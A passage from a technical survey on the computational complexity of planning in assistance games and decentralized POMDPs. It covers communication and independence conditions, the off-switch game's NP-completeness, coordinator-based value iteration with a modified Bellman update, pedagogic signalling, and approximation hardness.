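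The complexity class depends on the length of these tables. Suppose the human looks into the fridge once, the robot looks into the cupboard once, each sees one of ten possible things, and from then on both observe the same events. The robot's table has ten lines however long they cook. The human's table has ten lines for each possible meal, because she also observes θ once. A planner can search the common histories branch by branch, as in any POMDP, and try every pair of tables at each step, so the problem is in PSPACE.

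If each side instead makes a new private observation at every step, the tables grow exponentially, and a planner limited to polynomial memory soon cannot store them.

### Free, costly and unreliable communication

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) splits each step into two phases. The agents first exchange messages, which arrive instantly and without error, and then act. If sending messages doesn't reduce the reward and a message can carry a whole observation, truthfully reporting every observation is optimal, because each agent can use the reports to work out which messages any other scheme would have produced, even one with silences or lies, and act as it would have acted on them.

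A team whose members share all their observations acts as a single controller. Pynadath and Tambe conclude that planning for such a team is PSPACE-complete, as it is for a POMDP, and P-complete if the pooled observations reveal the state.

Full reporting in an assistance game would include θ, which people find hard to state. But the problem drops to PSPACE even if both sides report only what they observe of the world, because θ is then the only private information left and the coordinator's tables stay short.

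Letting agents exchange messages does not lower the problem's complexity class if each message carries a penalty, because the penalty may be so high that the planner faces the original problem without messages (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004). *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, the same paper, also proves that when pooled observations reveal the state and every message carries the same penalty, no language achieves a higher reward than one in which agents send their latest observation. A designer might have agents exchange instructions or commitments to make planning easier, but in this case they cannot raise the best achievable reward.

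Unreliable communication has the same effect on the class. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) models agents whose chance to share information depends on the state and on their actions, as when jamming blocks a radio link in some places. Planning in this model is NEXP-complete, since a team that never gets a connection is a special case.

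In experiments, the value of partial sharing varies widely. In a seven-step task in which aircraft and boats evacuate patients, the best policies score 3.27 with no sharing, 6.36 with partial sharing and 6.62 with full sharing. In a test problem where two agents listen at two doors, one of which hides a tiger, partial sharing achieves 57% of the value of full sharing at ten steps. In a firefighting problem, it adds no value. The effect on computing time also varies. The ten-step tiger problem takes 271 seconds without sharing and less than one second with partial sharing, but in one version of a problem with Mars rovers, partial sharing raises the time from 4 seconds to 143 without changing the value. The complexity class is the same in all these cases, so it is a poor guide to how much a particular channel helps.

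Unlike an unreliable link, a guaranteed delay of any fixed length keeps the problem in PSPACE. For example, if each side learns everything the other has observed three steps late, only the last three observations are private. With two possible observations per step, the coordinator's tables then have at most eight lines. The problem also stays in PSPACE if the two sides share everything at regular intervals of fixed length.

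### Agents that leave each other alone

Some teams share a reward but otherwise work apart. Goldman and Zilberstein use the example of two rovers on Mars that try to meet. Each knows its own position, and neither can see the other or affect its movement. The state then splits into two local states, $s = (s_1, s_2)$, and the transitions are independent:

$$P(s_1', s_2' \mid s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2) = P_1(s_1' \mid s_1, a_1)\, P_2(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2).$$

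Observations are independent if each agent's observation depends only on its own local state and action. If both conditions hold and the pooled observations reveal the state, each agent always knows its own local state. A rover cannot infer the other rover's location from its own past route, so its policy needs only its current position and the time. For an agent with two local states and 20 steps, such a policy has 40 lines, while a table of all observation histories has 1,048,575. A computer can check policies this short in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. It is also NP-hard, because it includes the one-step team problem of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis as a special case. Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether independence lowers the complexity class when the pooled observations do not reveal the state.

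They also studied goal-oriented problems, in which every action has a cost and the team earns a reward only if it ends in a goal state. With this restriction alone, the problem is still NEXP-complete, because the tiling game can be made goal-oriented by having it end in a goal state whenever the agents' answers pass the test.

A goal can make a problem with independence much easier. If there is a single goal state and every action reduces the reward by the same amount, the problem is P-complete. For example, two rovers that must meet at the lander can each find the shortest route there by solving their own MDP. With several possible meeting places, a rover that runs late might do better by switching to a nearer one, but it can't tell its partner. Goldman and Zilberstein show that the problem stays P-complete if such a switch is never beneficial.

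These results are fragile. Allen and Zilberstein (2009), in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, relaxed the independence conditions in several small ways, and the class returned to NEXP each time:

- The reward splits into one part per agent, but the agents can affect each other's states and observations.
- The reward splits and each agent sees its own local state, but some actions work differently once the other agent has done something, such as finishing a subtask.
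- The reward and the effects of actions are separate, but the state decides which actions are available to each agent.

An everyday example of the last kind is two people who share a rowboat but otherwise ignore each other. Once one of them takes the boat across the river, the other can't cross. Allen and Zilberstein use interactions like these in their proofs to record one agent's answers in the other agent's state, which is enough to rebuild the tiling game with separate rewards.

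The number of interactions also affects the complexity class. When actions depend on earlier events, the problem is NEXP-complete if the number of dependencies can grow in proportion to the number of states, but it is in NP if the number of dependencies grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Allen and Zilberstein stress that their results concern the worst case, and that specialised methods have solved interesting instances of these models in reasonable time.

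The independence conditions rule out most of what makes an assistant useful. θ belongs to the user's part of the state, so an assistant can learn about θ by watching her only if its observations depend on her part, which violates independent observations. An assistant that hands her a tool or edits her files violates independent transitions. The NP result could still apply to an assistant that works apart from the user and loses some reward each time they exchange messages, since Goldman and Zilberstein show that independent problems remain NP-complete if each exchange reveals the full state. But that state includes θ, so the user would have to be able to state her goal.

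### A single decision

If each side makes one observation from a listed set and then one decision, the threshold question is in NP, as it is for the one-step team problem of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that the question is NP-complete even for a very simple assistance game of this kind.

In their game, an assistant can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or wait. If it waits, the human either lets the action go ahead or switches the assistant off. The human and the assistant each have a private observation of the state $S$. Both receive $u_a(S)$ if the action goes ahead and $u_o(S)$ if it does not.

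The proof reduces the maximum-cut problem to this game. An instance of that problem is a graph, a set of $n$ points with edges between some of them, and a number $k$. The question is whether someone can divide the points into two groups so that at least $k$ edges run between the groups. To build the game, let the state be a pair of points drawn at random, with all $n^2$ pairs equally likely. The human sees the first point, $v_H$, and the assistant sees the second, $v_A$. If the action does not go ahead, both receive 0. If it does, both receive

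$$u_a(v_H, v_A) = \begin{cases} -n^4 & \text{if } v_H = v_A, \\ n^2 & \text{if an edge joins } v_H \text{ and } v_A, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the graph has a cut with $k$ edges. The human allows the action when her point is in one group. The assistant waits when its point is in the other group and switches itself off otherwise. The action then goes ahead only when the two points are in different groups, so it never goes ahead when they are the same. Each of the $k$ edges contributes $n^2$ with probability $1/n^2$, so the expected payoff is $k$.

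Suppose that some pair of deterministic policies has an expected payoff of at least $k$, where $k$ is at least 1. The assistant gains nothing by acting on its own, because the human has the same point with probability $1/n$, and the resulting loss of $n^4$ outweighs anything the edges at the assistant's point could add. So any policy that acts alone can switch off instead without lowering the expected payoff. There also can't be a point where the assistant waits and the human would allow the action, because it would lower the expected payoff by $n^2$, while all the edges together can add at most $n(n-1)$. The points where the human allows the action therefore don't overlap with the points where the assistant waits, and the expected payoff equals the number of edges between the two groups. Any leftover points can join either group without removing an edge from the cut, so the graph has a cut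 with at least $k$ edges.

In a triangle, for example, $n = 3$ and there are nine pairs. If the human allows the action at one corner and the assistant waits at the other two, the action goes ahead for two of the nine pairs, with a payoff of 9 each time, so the expected payoff is 2. An expected payoff of 3 would require a cut through all three edges, which is impossible in a triangle.

Planning becomes easy when one side knows everything the other has observed. Garber and colleagues prove that the informed side can then decide alone, even if it doesn't know the full state. The same holds if the other side can report everything it has observed. In an assistance game, the human's private observation includes her own preferences, so the assistant could decide alone only if she conveyed them. Planning also takes polynomial time if the human ignores what the assistant's behaviour reveals, because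 her policy is then fixed in advance.

The NP bound depends on a complete list of possible observations. In the 2000 version of the tiling game, each agent also makes only one choice that matters, but there are too many cells it may have been shown by then to list them all. An assistant that gathers evidence for hours before making a single decision can also have too many possible observations to list.

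### A coding assistant that has read more than its user

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to remove an old payments module from her company's software. She knows which features the finished program must keep, but the assistant does not. The assistant has read files she has never opened, and each contains a hint about whether a customer still depends on the module.

The assistant and the user both have private observations, because the user also hears things from colleagues that never appear in the files. New observations keep arriving, and after 30 files the assistant may have seen any of $2^{30}$ sequences of hints, about 1.07 billion. The assistant could paste every file into the chat, but the user would need time to read them, and a summary would leave things out, so communication is neither free nor complete. The user and the assistant also make many decisions while editing the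 same code, and the user's latest change can alter the result of the assistant's next test. None of the easier classes applies, which leaves the general partially observable assistance game. This does not prove that planning for coding assistants is NEXP-hard, which would take a reduction that builds the tiling game out of files, edits and users.

A developer could change the design to put the problem in an easier class. For example, the developer could require both sides to report everything they have observed except θ after every three files. The assistant would then never have more than three unreported hints, which allow at most eight possible sequences, and the problem would be in PSPACE. However, the user would have to read the reports and pass on what she hears from her colleagues.

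Another way is to let the assistant read all 30 files first, count the hints that point to a dependent customer, and then decide once whether to remove the module, ask the user, or leave the module alone. The count has 31 possible values. If all the hints are equally reliable, it keeps all the information relevant to the decision. This is an off-switch game, so it belongs to an NP-complete family, but this instance is easy to solve. If the user can be in one of four situations, she has $2^4 = 16$ possible policies for answering the assistant. For each policy, a planner can find the assistant's best action for each count separately, which takes $16 \times 31 \times 3 = 1{,}488$ comparisons in total.

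The developer's description of the problem also matters, because all these classes measure effort relative to the size of a description that lists every state. In the example, the state records little more than whether a customer depends on the module. A model that recorded whether each of the 30 files used the module would have at least $2^{30}$ states, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states could still be too slow.

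The table gives the classes for two agents with a shared reward and a horizon shorter than the number of states.

| Situation | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides know the goal and see the full state | P-complete | The problem is an MDP |
| θ is the only private information | In PSPACE | The human's table has one line per possible goal |
| Each side makes private observations only once | In PSPACE | The coordinator's tables stay short |
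| Both sides share all world observations after a fixed delay | In PSPACE | Only recent observations and θ are private |
| Both sides share everything, including θ, freely and at once | PSPACE-complete, or P-complete if pooled observations reveal the state | The team acts as one agent |
| Communication is costly or unreliable | NEXP-complete | The team may never be able to share anything |
| Transitions and observations are independent, and pooled observations reveal the state | NP-complete | Policies need only the local state and the time |
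| The same, with a single known goal state and equal action costs | P-complete | Each agent takes its own cheapest route |
| The problem is goal-oriented but has no independence | NEXP-complete | The tiling game can end in a goal state |
| Only the rewards are independent | NEXP-complete | One agent's state can record the other's answers |
| Rewards are independent, agents see their local states, and a few earlier events affect later actions | In NP if the number of dependencies is logarithmic in the number of states | The planner has few interactions to consider |
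| Each side makes one listed observation and one decision | NP-complete | Policies are short, but the choices depend on each other |
| The same off-switch game, but one side knows all that the other observes | Polynomial time | The better-informed side decides alone |
| Private observations recur and no other restriction applies | NEXP-complete | Any two-agent Dec-POMDP is an assistance game with one possible θ |

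## Solving an assistance game when both sides see the world

In the tiling game of Bernstein and colleagues, each agent accumulates private bits until it may have been shown any of about $10^{12}$ cells. In an assistance game where both sides see the world state and each other's actions, the human's only private information is her goal θ, which never changes and is one item from a list in the problem's description. The robot has no private information, because the human sees everything it sees. A table of what she would do next under each possible goal therefore has $|\Theta|$ lines, however many steps have passed. This allows a planner to treat the two players as a single decision maker.

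### A coordinator who sees what both sides see

The method comes from control theory. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) introduces it with a one-step problem, which we can adapt to the kitchen. Suppose both cooks can see whether the oven is on, but only the human can see whether there is meat in the fridge, and only the robot can see whether there is bread in the cupboard. Each then chooses one of two actions. A cook's rule gives an action for each of the four combinations of oven state and private observation, so each cook has $2^4 = 16$ possible rules, and there are $16^2 = 256$ pairs of rules.

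The coordinator described earlier would see the oven but not the fridge or the cupboard, and would give each cook a two-line table, which Nayyar and colleagues call a prescription. The expected reward is the sum of a part for "on" and a part for "off", so the coordinator can maximise each part separately. Each cook has four possible prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs to compare if the oven is on and 16 if it is off, or 32 in total instead of 256. This method still finds the best pair of four-line rules, because any four-line rule splits into two prescriptions and any two prescriptions combine into a four-line rule.

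With many steps, the coordinator faces a POMDP. Its hidden state consists of the world state and both sides' private information, its actions are pairs of prescriptions $(\gamma^H, \gamma^R)$, and its observations are whatever both sides newly learn. If $\pi$ is its belief over hidden states and $\pi'$ the belief one step later, the best achievable value satisfies

$$V_t(\pi) = \max_{\gamma^H,\, \gamma^R} \mathbb{E}\left[ R_t + V_{t+1}(\pi') \mid \pi, \gamma^H, \gamma^R \right],$$

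which a planner can solve backwards from the last step. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every joint policy of the team corresponds to a policy of the coordinator with the same value, and the reverse. An optimal policy for the coordinator is therefore optimal for the team.

The two sides do not need an actual coordinator. Mahajan and Mannan (2013) point out in *Decentralized stochastic control* that the coordinator uses only information that both sides have, so each side can do the same computation and arrive at the same prescriptions. The drawback they note is that the planner must choose whole functions, whereas an ordinary planner chooses actions.

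Choosing the best prescriptions can be hard even in a single step. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) proves this for the case where both sides have private information. The choice is hard in that case because it is the one-step team problem. In a general Dec-POMDP, the prescriptions also keep growing, and the coordinator's hidden state has to include both private histories.

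### A POMDP with one state for each world state and goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the method to their assistance game, where both of these problems are much smaller. The robot knows nothing that the human doesn't, so its prescription is a single action $a^R$. The human's prescription is a rule $\delta$ that assigns an action to each goal. The coordinator's hidden state is a pair $(s, \theta)$, so the POMDP has $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ states. In a two-step kitchen, for example, the cooks prepare at most four units of food in total. Three ingredients can be combined in 35 ways to make at most four units, and there are two recipes, so the POMDP has 70 states.

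Both players see $s$, so the only uncertainty is about θ. Suppose the human is following rule $\delta$ and takes action $a$. Bayes' rule then removes every goal for which $\delta$ prescribes something else and rescales the rest:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\, \mathbb{1}[\delta(\theta) = a]}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\, \mathbb{1}[\delta(\theta') = a]} .$$

If the human's rule is "bread for a sandwich, tomatoes for soup", the robot learns which meal she wants from her first action. If her rule is "bread for either", the robot's belief stays at 1/2 when she chooses bread. How much the robot learns from that choice depends on her rule, so the planner has to choose her rule and the robot's response together.

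Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the world state, the robot's belief and, for the human, the goal θ. Neither player has to remember the game's history. The human has to track the robot's belief, even though she knows the goal, because her best action depends on what the robot has yet to learn.

The problem is still in PSPACE, but trying every rule takes a long time. The coordinator has

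$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A^R|$$

actions at every step. With four human actions and ten goals, there are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ rules for the human, to be combined with each action of the robot. An eleventh goal would quadruple the number. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the reduced problem could still be very challenging for this reason.

### Finding the human's best rule one goal at a time

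Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid searching through these rules. They start from value iteration, a standard POMDP algorithm that builds plans backwards from the last step. A conditional plan $\sigma = (a^R, v)$ specifies the robot's current action $a^R$ and the plan $v(a^H)$ it follows after each possible human action $a^H$. For every plan, the algorithm stores the expected reward $\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta)$ in each state $s$ under each goal $\theta$. A plan's value at a belief $b$ is the average of these expected rewards, weighted by $b$.

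Suppose the planner has settled on a plan $\sigma$ for the robot and wants the best rule for the human. Under goal θ, her action $a$ leads to an expected future reward of

$$Q_H(s, \theta, a, \sigma) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a, a^R)\, \alpha_{v(a)}(s', \theta).$$

The value of a whole rule $\delta$ is the average of $Q_H(s, \theta, \delta(\theta), \sigma)$ over goals. Each term in this average contains only one line of the rule, so the planner can choose the lines separately:

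$$\max_{\delta} \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_H(s, \theta, \delta(\theta), \sigma) = \sum_\theta b(\theta) \max_{a} Q_H(s, \theta, a, \sigma).$$

With four actions and ten goals, this means evaluating 40 numbers rather than a million rules. The best line for each goal doesn't depend on $b$ either, so the planner can build the maximum into the stored values. The result is the modified Bellman update:

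$$\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta) = R(s; \theta) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s', \theta).$$

The planner now searches only over the robot's actions. The maximum represents a calculation the human could do herself, since she knows θ, sees the state and is assumed to know how the robot will respond. If the robot had private observations too, the planner would have to choose a rule for the robot instead of a single action, and the number of such rules would again be exponential.

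Malik and colleagues prove that the update preserves optimality and reduces the time and memory for one step of value iteration by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$. The savings compound over several steps. In the two-recipe kitchen, each cook has four possible actions, so the coordinator has $4^2 \cdot 4 = 64$ actions. The standard method can generate $64 \cdot 64^4$ two-step plans, a little over a billion, while the modified one can generate $4 \cdot 4^4 = 1{,}024$. The actual numbers are smaller because both methods discard plans that cannot be optimal at each step. Even with the modified update, there can be $4 \cdot 1{,}024^4$ three-step plans, or about $4.4 \times 10^{12}$, before any are discarded.

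The update can also represent a human who makes mistakes. The planner replaces the maximum with an average over her actions, weighted by the probability that she takes each one. A common choice is the Boltzmann model,

$$\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta, \sigma) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, Q_H(s, \theta, a^H, \sigma)\right),$$

in which she acts at random if $\beta = 0$ and nearly always picks the best action if $\beta$ is large. She still responds to the robot, unlike the human who cooks by habit, because $Q_H$ depends on the robot's plan.

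The proof of optimality relies on the maximum, though, and doesn't carry over to every model of this kind. Suppose a human with $\beta = 5$ has a good action worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. She rarely picks the bad one, so the average reward is 0.993. If the robot responds better to the bad action, raising its value to 0.5, she picks it more often and the average falls to 0.962. Value iteration would discard the robot's worse response to the bad action, even though the team does better with it.

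### How much faster the cooking problems become

Malik and colleagues timed both versions of exact value iteration on a computer with 16 GB of memory. They used the cooking task with two ingredients, which gave each cook three possible actions, including doing nothing.

| Recipes | Coordinator's actions | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 s | 0.11 s |
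| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

Adding a third recipe made the standard method take about 89 times as long, and the modified one less than twice as long. Adding ingredients slowed both methods more, because it gives the robot as well as the human more actions. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

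Exact value iteration only works for small games, so Malik and colleagues also built the update into two approximate algorithms. One is POMCP, a tree search that estimates the value of actions by simulating possible futures. With four recipes, four ingredients and 30,000 simulations, the modified search achieved an average value of 0.631 ± 0.221, compared with 0.429 ± 0.183 for ordinary POMCP and 0.511 ± 0.124 for FV-POMCP, a variant for teams whose members can observe each other. Those ranges overlap, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. The difference is clearer in games with six or seven ingredients, where only the modified search solved the problem within 30,000 simulations.

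The other algorithm, point-based value iteration, plans for a sample of beliefs instead of all of them. On the five-ingredient problem, the standard version found a plan worth 0 after an hour. The modified version reached the maximum of 0.9025 with five, six and seven ingredients.

A second test suggests that the gain extends beyond cooking. A human and a Mars rover collect rocks on a 5 × 5 grid, and only the human knows which kinds are valuable. The modified tree search found the optimal policy within two hours when each side could take two steps per turn. Both other searches ran out of memory when the rover could take more than one step per turn.

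### Waiting as a signal

The solutions to these games include behaviour that would make no sense for someone cooking alone. In the two-recipe kitchen with two steps (two bread and one meat for a sandwich; one bread, one meat and two tomatoes for soup), suppose the robot prepares meat first. It then adds bread if the human did nothing in the first step, adds tomatoes if she prepared bread or tomatoes, and does nothing if she prepared meat. The table gives the reward she can still achieve after each of her possible first actions, ignoring discounting.

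| Her first action | She wants a sandwich | She wants soup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Bread | 0 | 1 |
| Tomatoes | 0 | 1 |
| Meat | 0 | 0 |

If she does nothing, there is one unit of meat on the table. She and the robot then each add a slice of bread at the same time, which completes the sandwich. If she starts with bread, the robot adds tomatoes and ruins the sandwich.

The modified update takes the highest number in each column, so she should wait if she wants a sandwich and prepare tomatoes or bread if she wants soup. Both columns have a maximum of 1, so the plan succeeds whichever meal she wants. The planner fills in eight entries instead of comparing the sixteen rules she could follow.

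Malik and colleagues report a solution of this kind, in which the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting brings her no closer to the sandwich, and its only use is to show the robot what she wants. Researchers call a human pedagogic if she chooses actions partly to reveal her goal, and an assistant pragmatic if it interprets her actions as chosen for that purpose. Both behaviours follow from maximising the reward that the two players share, without anyone programming them into the game.

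For comparison, Malik and colleagues planned for a human who cooks as if she were alone and a robot that interprets her actions accordingly, as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. If she wants a sandwich, she begins with bread or meat, each half the time. If she wants soup, she begins with any of the three ingredients, each a third of the time. Seeing bread then raises the robot's probability for the sandwich only to

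$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/3} = \frac{3}{5}.$$

Across games with different numbers of recipes, this pair made the wrong meal up to half the time, while the optimal pair always made the right one.

Teaching can be worthwhile even when it means giving up some reward. In an example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each on its own. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over $\theta$ between 0 and 1.

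Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so that she slightly prefers staples. She would earn 1.02 by making two staples, compared with 1.00 for one of each. But the robot would take two staples as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 on her own move and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

Making two staples yields a total of $92(1 - \theta)$, and making one of each yields 51. She should therefore make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between $41/92$ and $51/92$ (roughly 0.446 to 0.554). An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

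It is less certain whether real people behave like this. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which twelve people cooked with two virtual robots. The first robot's plan assumed a pedagogic human, and the second's assumed a human who cooks as if alone. The first robot did significantly better with five recipes, but no better with two, three or four, and the overall difference was marginal (p = 0.08). Ten of the twelve participants preferred the first robot. The participants were all aged 18 to 25 and mostly had a technical background, and the experimenters had told them which robot was designed to be taught. Many said they had behaved in much the same way with both, which suggests that some people signal their goals without being asked, at least in a game of two steps.

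### Agreeing on what an action means

The robot in the sandwich example has another plan that works equally well for both meals. Suppose it responds to bread by doing nothing and otherwise acts as before. A human who wants a sandwich can then begin with bread and add the second slice herself, while one who wants soup begins with tomatoes.

The players cannot mix the two plans, however. Under the first plan, bread is a good way to start a soup. If the human starts with bread but the robot follows the second plan, the robot stands idle, and she cannot add the two missing units of tomatoes in one step. The soup is ruined even though each player followed half of an optimal pair. The players need a convention for choosing between such pairs, and neither the reduction to a POMDP nor the modified update provides one.

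Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the problem of several optimal policy pairs to future work, though they thought the optimal policies might help train people to teach better. The players must also agree on the prior $P_0$. The human plans her signals around the robot's belief, so if she is wrong about its starting belief, she may think she has made her goal clear when the robot still favours another. Malik and colleagues' simulations with mismatched humans show that much of the benefit depends on whether the human signals at all.

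### What stays hard when the goal never changes

Removing the human's rules leaves a POMDP over beliefs about θ. Solving it exactly is still too slow for an assistant to do while it works, so Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study a special class of games that can be solved exactly with one round of best responses.

The number of goals also remains an obstacle. The modified update is no longer exponential in $|\Theta|$, but it stores a value for every goal in every state. That is easy for ten goals but impossible for the $10^{400}$ goals in the Minecraft experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues, who used a learned planner instead. By their count, previously solved assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer.

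The POMDP can be hard to solve even though the hidden fact never changes. Fern and colleagues proved that their hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete even if the outcome of every action is certain. The proof uses logical formulas of the form "for every $x_1$ there is an $x_2$ such that for every $x_3$ ... all of these clauses are true". Deciding whether such a formula holds is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

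In the game built from a formula, each clause is a possible goal for the user. The user sets the "for every" variables by flipping a coin, and the assistant sets the "there is" variables. The reward is 1 if the user's clause is true. The assistant doesn't know which clause that is, so it can guarantee the reward only if it can make every clause true however the coins land. It can do this exactly when the formula is true.

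This user flips coins whatever the assistant does, and Fern and colleagues themselves call the resulting problems "quite pathological", because her actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late. A cooperative human would set the variables in whatever way made her clause true. But the proof needs only a small change to cover her as well:

1. Let the environment flip the coins where both players can see them, and leave the human just two actions, waiting and stopping.
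2. The game ends when she stops, and the team earns 1 if the variable set last makes her clause true.
3. As long as she waits, the robot learns nothing except that she hasn't stopped. Its choices along this one path must therefore work for every clause.

The team can again guarantee the reward exactly when the formula is true. So when the horizon is shorter than the number of states, the assistance game is PSPACE-complete even if the human cooperates perfectly.

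This argument depends on chance in the environment. If every action in an assistance game has only one possible outcome, the coordinator's POMDP is deterministic, and *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) lists deterministic POMDPs among the problems in NP. The certificate for an assistance game is short because each combination of starting state and goal leads to only one course of play. A computer can add up the rewards along these courses and check that the robot always acts the same way after the same observations. The kitchen game is deterministic in this sense. Fern and colleagues' problem also has deterministic dynamics, but it stays harder because the user's actions involve chance.

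Planning without a prior over goals is not easier in general. Bovy and colleagues describe problems in which an agent sees the full state but doesn't know which of several environments it is in, and has to do as well as possible in the worst of them. With a finite horizon, these problems are also PSPACE-complete.

If the hidden fact selects one of several MDPs with known probabilities, the problem is called a latent MDP. Finding an optimal policy for one is PSPACE-hard, and *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) adds that storing such a policy can take exponential space. That paper studies how to learn an unknown model and assumes that a separate planner is available.

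Planning is easier if the agent can quickly tell the candidate MDPs apart. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024) studies $L$ candidates whose transitions differ by at least a margin $\delta$. The agent spends an opening phase working out which MDP it is in, then acts as though it knew. For $A$ actions and a permitted error $\varepsilon$, planning time grows roughly as

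$$A^{\log(L/\varepsilon)/\delta^2}.$$

The exponent depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, but it becomes very large when the margin is small. For an assistant, the margin would depend on how differently people act when they want different things. The paper also argues that growth of this kind is hard to avoid, assuming the exponential time hypothesis.

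## How close to optimal a fast algorithm can be guaranteed to come

The tiling game of Bernstein and colleagues is hard to play optimally, but a simple policy comes very close. Both agents echo their cells truthfully and name tile-0 whatever cells they have seen. Identical cells then get identical tiles and the corner gets tile-0, so the agents can lose a point only if their cells are neighbours. On the board of side $2^{20}$, two random cells are neighbours with a probability below $4 \cdot 2^{-40}$, or about $3.6 \times 10^{-12}$. No policy can score above 0, so this one, which takes no planning, comes within four trillionths of a point of the optimum, even if the puzzle has no solution.

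A developer would gladly accept a near-optimal policy. NEXP-completeness leaves open whether some fast planner can always find one, and the answer depends on what counts as near-optimal.

### What counts as close

One possible guarantee is that the planner's result is always within a fixed error, say 1, of the best expected reward. Achieving this is NEXP-hard for the rather uninformative reason that rewards can be scaled up. Every run of the five-phase tiling game on this board has a probability of at least $2^{-91}$, so if the puzzle has no solution, every joint policy has an expected reward of $-2^{-91}$ or less. Multiplying all rewards by $2^{93}$, a number with only 94 binary digits, makes the best expected reward 0 if the puzzle has a solution and −4 or less if it has none. An estimate with an error of at most 1 is then enough to distinguish the two cases.

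*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) uses the same scaling for POMDPs. It shows that when rewards are never negative, a fast algorithm with a fixed error exists if and only if fast algorithms can come within any chosen percentage of the best value.

A guarantee on losses, such as "at most ten times the smallest possible loss", is no easier to give. When the smallest possible loss in the tiling game is 0, ten times that is also 0, so the planner would have to play perfectly to meet the guarantee.

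That leaves a guaranteed fraction of the best reward, in problems where rewards are never negative. A planner with approximation factor $c$ always satisfies

$$V(\pi) \ge c \cdot \max_{\pi'} V(\pi').$$

Lusena and colleagues write $1 - \varepsilon$ for $c$. By this measure, the tiling game does not show that coming close to the optimum is hard. If the team received 1 for passing the test and 0 for failing it, the tile-0 policy would earn more than 99.9999999% of the optimum. Proving that it is hard requires a game in which every policy does badly when the puzzle has no solution.

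### An examiner who questions two provers

Interactive proofs provide such games. In the protocols of Babai, Fortnow and Lund, two provers can always convince the examiner of a true claim, but have at most a 1/3 chance of convincing the examiner of a false one, whatever they agreed beforehand. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein applied this model to team planning in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003) and found complexity bounds that still hold when an approximate solution is enough. Goldman and Zilberstein summarise the result as showing that approximating the best joint policy of a Dec-MDP is still as hard as NEXP.

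The simplest way to turn a protocol into a team problem is to make the provers the agents and the examiner the environment, with a reward of 1 if the examiner accepts. But the examiner's memory then becomes part of the state, and 100 bits of memory give $2^{100}$ states, too many to list in a table. This conversion therefore proves hardness only for problems in compact form, where a short program computes the transition probabilities. Bernstein and colleagues' theorem and Allen's work on competing teams both assume explicit tables.

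How close a fast algorithm can be guaranteed to come to optimal can depend on the form of the input. A computer can solve a fully observable MDP exactly in polynomial time if the MDP is given as tables. But Lusena and colleagues prove, without any unproven assumption, that if the MDP is given only as a compact description, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a fixed error.

For teams, though, the hardness survives with explicit tables. To see why, take a logical formula with exponentially many clauses, each of which says that at least one of three conditions holds, such as "$x_4$ is true or $x_7$ is false or $x_9$ is true". A small circuit computes each clause from its number. A standard consequence of the work on interactive proofs is that it is NEXP-hard to distinguish formulas that some assignment satisfies completely from formulas in which every assignment violates at least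 a fixed fraction $\delta$ of the clauses. One round of the game goes as follows:

1. The environment draws a clause number at random and shows it to agent 1 bit by bit.
2. Agent 1 writes out the circuit's computation of that clause. The environment secretly picks one step at random and checks it, using the same trick of remembering a few bits as in the echo phase of the tiling game.
3. The computation ends with the names of the clause's three variables, which agent 1 spells out side by side. The environment secretly picks one of them and passes its name on to agent 2.
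4. Agent 1 gives a value for each of the three variables, and agent 2 gives a value for the one it has seen. The team passes if agent 1's values make the clause true and the two agents agree on the shared variable.

The environment stores only a counter, the location of its spot check and a few bits, not the clause itself, so tables of polynomial size can describe it.

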